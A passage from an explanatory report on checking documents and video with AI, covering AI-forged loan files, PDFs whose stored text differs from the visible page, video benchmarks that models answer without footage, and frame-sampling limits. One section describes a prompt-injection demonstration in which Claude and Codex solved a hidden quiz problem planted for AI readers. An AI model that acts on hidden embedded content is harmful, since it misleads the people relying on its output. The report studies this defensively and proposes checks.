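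In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested professionals on a more realistic task. An AI coding agent replaced the name, address and account identifiers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms, producing 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants. Three people with lending experience each reviewed one applicant's documents without knowing that they included forgeries. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) cited something the editing had changed, and 115 raised no concern.

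In all 14 cases they caught, reviewers cited mismatched identifiers, such as two different account numbers in one statement. The researchers had knowingly left these mismatches in the files. Reviewers noticed them in 9 of the 23 cases where a file contradicted itself and 5 of the 78 where it contradicted only another file. They also complained about cropped-looking text and odd backgrounds, but the genuine documents had the same features.

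The study had only three reviewers, and it included no genuine files, so it can't measure a false alarm rate. Scam.ai, the company behind it, has a commercial interest in the problem, and AIForge-Doc also has an author at the company. Still, the result suggests a check that doesn't require skill at spotting forgeries. An ordinary program can compare every account number and taxpayer number across an applicant's documents, and fatigue or haste won't make it miss 73 of 78 mismatches. It would find nothing if the forger had made the details consistent, and the lender has to ask the bank to catch that kind of forgery.

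Forged identity documents may be harder to produce. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several families of image models and found that they imitated the surface appearance of identity documents but not their structural and forensic details. But a VLM that receives only a small photograph of a card may have little more than its surface appearance to judge by.

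### Stored text that doesn't match the page

Many invoices arrive as PDF files. A PDF contains instructions for drawing the page and often also text that software can search or copy. The two usually agree, but the format doesn't guarantee it. The stored text can contain a sentence that the page doesn't show, or give a different total. A clerk who looks at the page and an AI system that reads the stored text can therefore get different information from the same file.

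*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) demonstrated the problem in November with two versions of an algebra quiz. One had five problems and an optional challenge. The other looked the same on the page, but its stored text also contained a sixth problem and several instructions aimed at AI systems. Howard asked the assistants Claude and Codex for a complete answer sheet to each version.

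Given the altered version, both assistants solved the sixth problem. Claude noted that the problem wasn't on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex said it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but still solved the hidden problem. Neither complied with the stranger requests, such as one involving a cryptographic signature. Recognising hidden text as suspicious was therefore not enough to stop the assistants from acting on it when it looked ordinary.

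This was a small demonstration, with one run for each assistant and version, so it gives no failure rate. Howard also didn't control how the assistants processed the files. The demonstration does show that a harmless-looking addition can succeed where an obvious command fails. On an invoice, the equivalent would be an extra line item or a second account number, either of which would look just like the material the checker is supposed to read.

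A company can find such differences by turning each page into an image, reading the image with conventional OCR and comparing the result with the stored text. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the OCR tool docTR misread about 0.55% of the words on clean English pages, or roughly three words on a page of 600. Requiring an exact match would therefore flag nearly every page, so the program should look for whole phrases that appear in only one version and for any difference in amounts, dates or account numbers.

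Comparing the stored text with the visible page would not catch an edit that changes both, as in Ren and colleagues' loan documents. The comparison is also impossible for a scan without stored text.

A simpler defence is to leave the stored text out of the checker's input, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered about 73% of questions about a set of company documents from page images, 63% from extracted text, and 73% from both together. Supplying text can also do harm when the text is wrong. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), a Qwen model given a manuscript image and Tesseract's reading of it had a character error rate of 60.6%. The rate rose to 81.6% when the model was given the same image with Tesseract's reading of a different page. The handwriting was evidently very hard to read, and Barua and colleagues'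 results suggest that a clearer page would have had more influence on the model's output.

### Questions about video that need no video

Models that check video can also answer from the question instead of the footage, and video benchmarks often give high scores for this. Asadi and colleagues found high mirage scores on benchmarks that included videos. On the more recent *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), which concerns care for people with dementia, the four models that did best without video were Gemma 3 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Qwen3-VL models. They answered 82.3–84.8% of the questions correctly from the text alone. When the researchers added between 8 and 128 video frames, the models' scores changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 points, even at each model's best setting.

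Many of the questions didn't depend on what happened in the video. Qwen3-VL-32B answered every question on clinical safety correctly without seeing any frames, because those questions ask what a carer should do in principle, whereas a family that installs a camera wants to know what the carer did. The benchmark sorts questions into three groups: those answerable from text, those that require visual evidence, and those that require the frames in order. Only the last group tests whether a model can follow an event, because a single frame can show a person on the floor but not whether they fell or lay down.

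The wording of the answer options can also reveal the correct answer. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) describes a question from Video-MME, a widely used benchmark, whose options include vague places, such as under a car, and one oddly detailed description of a Spider-Man with robotic arms. A model can pick the detailed option without seeing the video. In other cases, GPT-4o eliminated implausible options or hallucinated a scene that happened to fit.

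As with photographs, these scores don't show that the models ignore video, but a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can monitor camera footage. A better test would be to film the same routine twice, once done properly and once with a step left out, and ask the model the same question about both videos.

### Events between the frames

Even a model that uses every image it receives can't report an event that none of them shows. Software usually gives a VLM a sample of frames instead of the whole video. With n evenly spaced frames from a clip of T seconds, the frames are T ÷ n seconds apart. If an event lasts d seconds and its timing is random, then, ignoring the ends of the clip,

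chance that at least one frame shows it = d × n ÷ T, up to a maximum of 1.

Eight frames from a two-minute clip are 15 seconds apart. A four-second event, such as someone taking a parcel from a doorstep, appears in one of them 4 ÷ 15 = 27% of the time. The checker misses the other 73% of such events, however good its vision is.

| Frames from a two-minute clip | Seconds between frames | Chance of showing a one-second event | Chance of showing a four-second event |
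|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 7% | 27% |
| 16 | 7.5 | 13% | 53% |
| 32 | 3.75 | 27% | 100% |
| 64 | 1.9 | 53% | 100% |
| 128 | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |

A hand on a parcel looks the same whether the person is delivering it or stealing it, so the checker needs at least two frames to tell which way the parcel is moving. With 32 frames, a four-second event always appears in at least one frame, but in two only about 7% of the time. It takes 60 frames, spaced no more than two seconds apart, to guarantee that two of them capture the event.

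The same event is easier to miss in a longer recording. When 128 frames are spread over an hour, they are 28 seconds apart and catch the event 14% of the time. Sampling one frame a second would solve this, but at the 2,691 visual tokens that newer Claude models use for a full-size screenshot, an hour of video would take 9.7 million tokens. Smaller frames would use fewer tokens but make small objects harder to see.

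Choosing frames more cleverly can help. *TempCore* (2025) found that, on every benchmark it examined, the choice of frames mattered most when the model received the fewest. A CLIP-like model can pick the frames that best match the question. This works well on LongVideoBench, where questions describe people's clothing and position in detail, but a question like "Did anything go wrong last night?" contains no such description to match. If the software searched for frames that match a guard's written report, it might select those that support the report and leave out those that contradict it.

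### From benchmark scores to a working camera

A city or police force that uses a VLM to watch cameras needs to know the model's miss rate and false alarm rate. The accuracy scores from *DementiaCare-Bench* and Video-MME don't measure either. They also come from clips that someone selected to ask questions about, whereas almost all ordinary surveillance footage shows nothing happening.

That makes even a low rate of false alarms a problem. Suppose a camera produces 720 two-minute clips a day, one of which contains a four-second incident. With eight frames per clip, a checker that recognized every incident visible in a frame would catch one about every four days. If it also raised a false alarm on 2% of the ordinary clips, staff would receive about 14 false alarms a day, or roughly 54 for every real one, and might well stop looking.

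An operator can measure both rates on its own cameras by staging incidents at random times and running the system on long stretches of ordinary footage. The staged incidents should vary in length, since a test with only long events would hide the sampling problem.

Text that accompanies footage needs its own test, because a caption, a guard's note or an on-screen label can be wrong. The experiments with still images give good reason to expect that a false note would sway some models, but they didn't measure how often this happens with video. The operator could show the checker the same clip with a true note, a false note and no note, as in the test of the agent's closing message.

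The operator should also record which frames the checker received. If the checker accepts a note saying the night was quiet, the record will show whether the checker disregarded a frame with a broken window or never received one.
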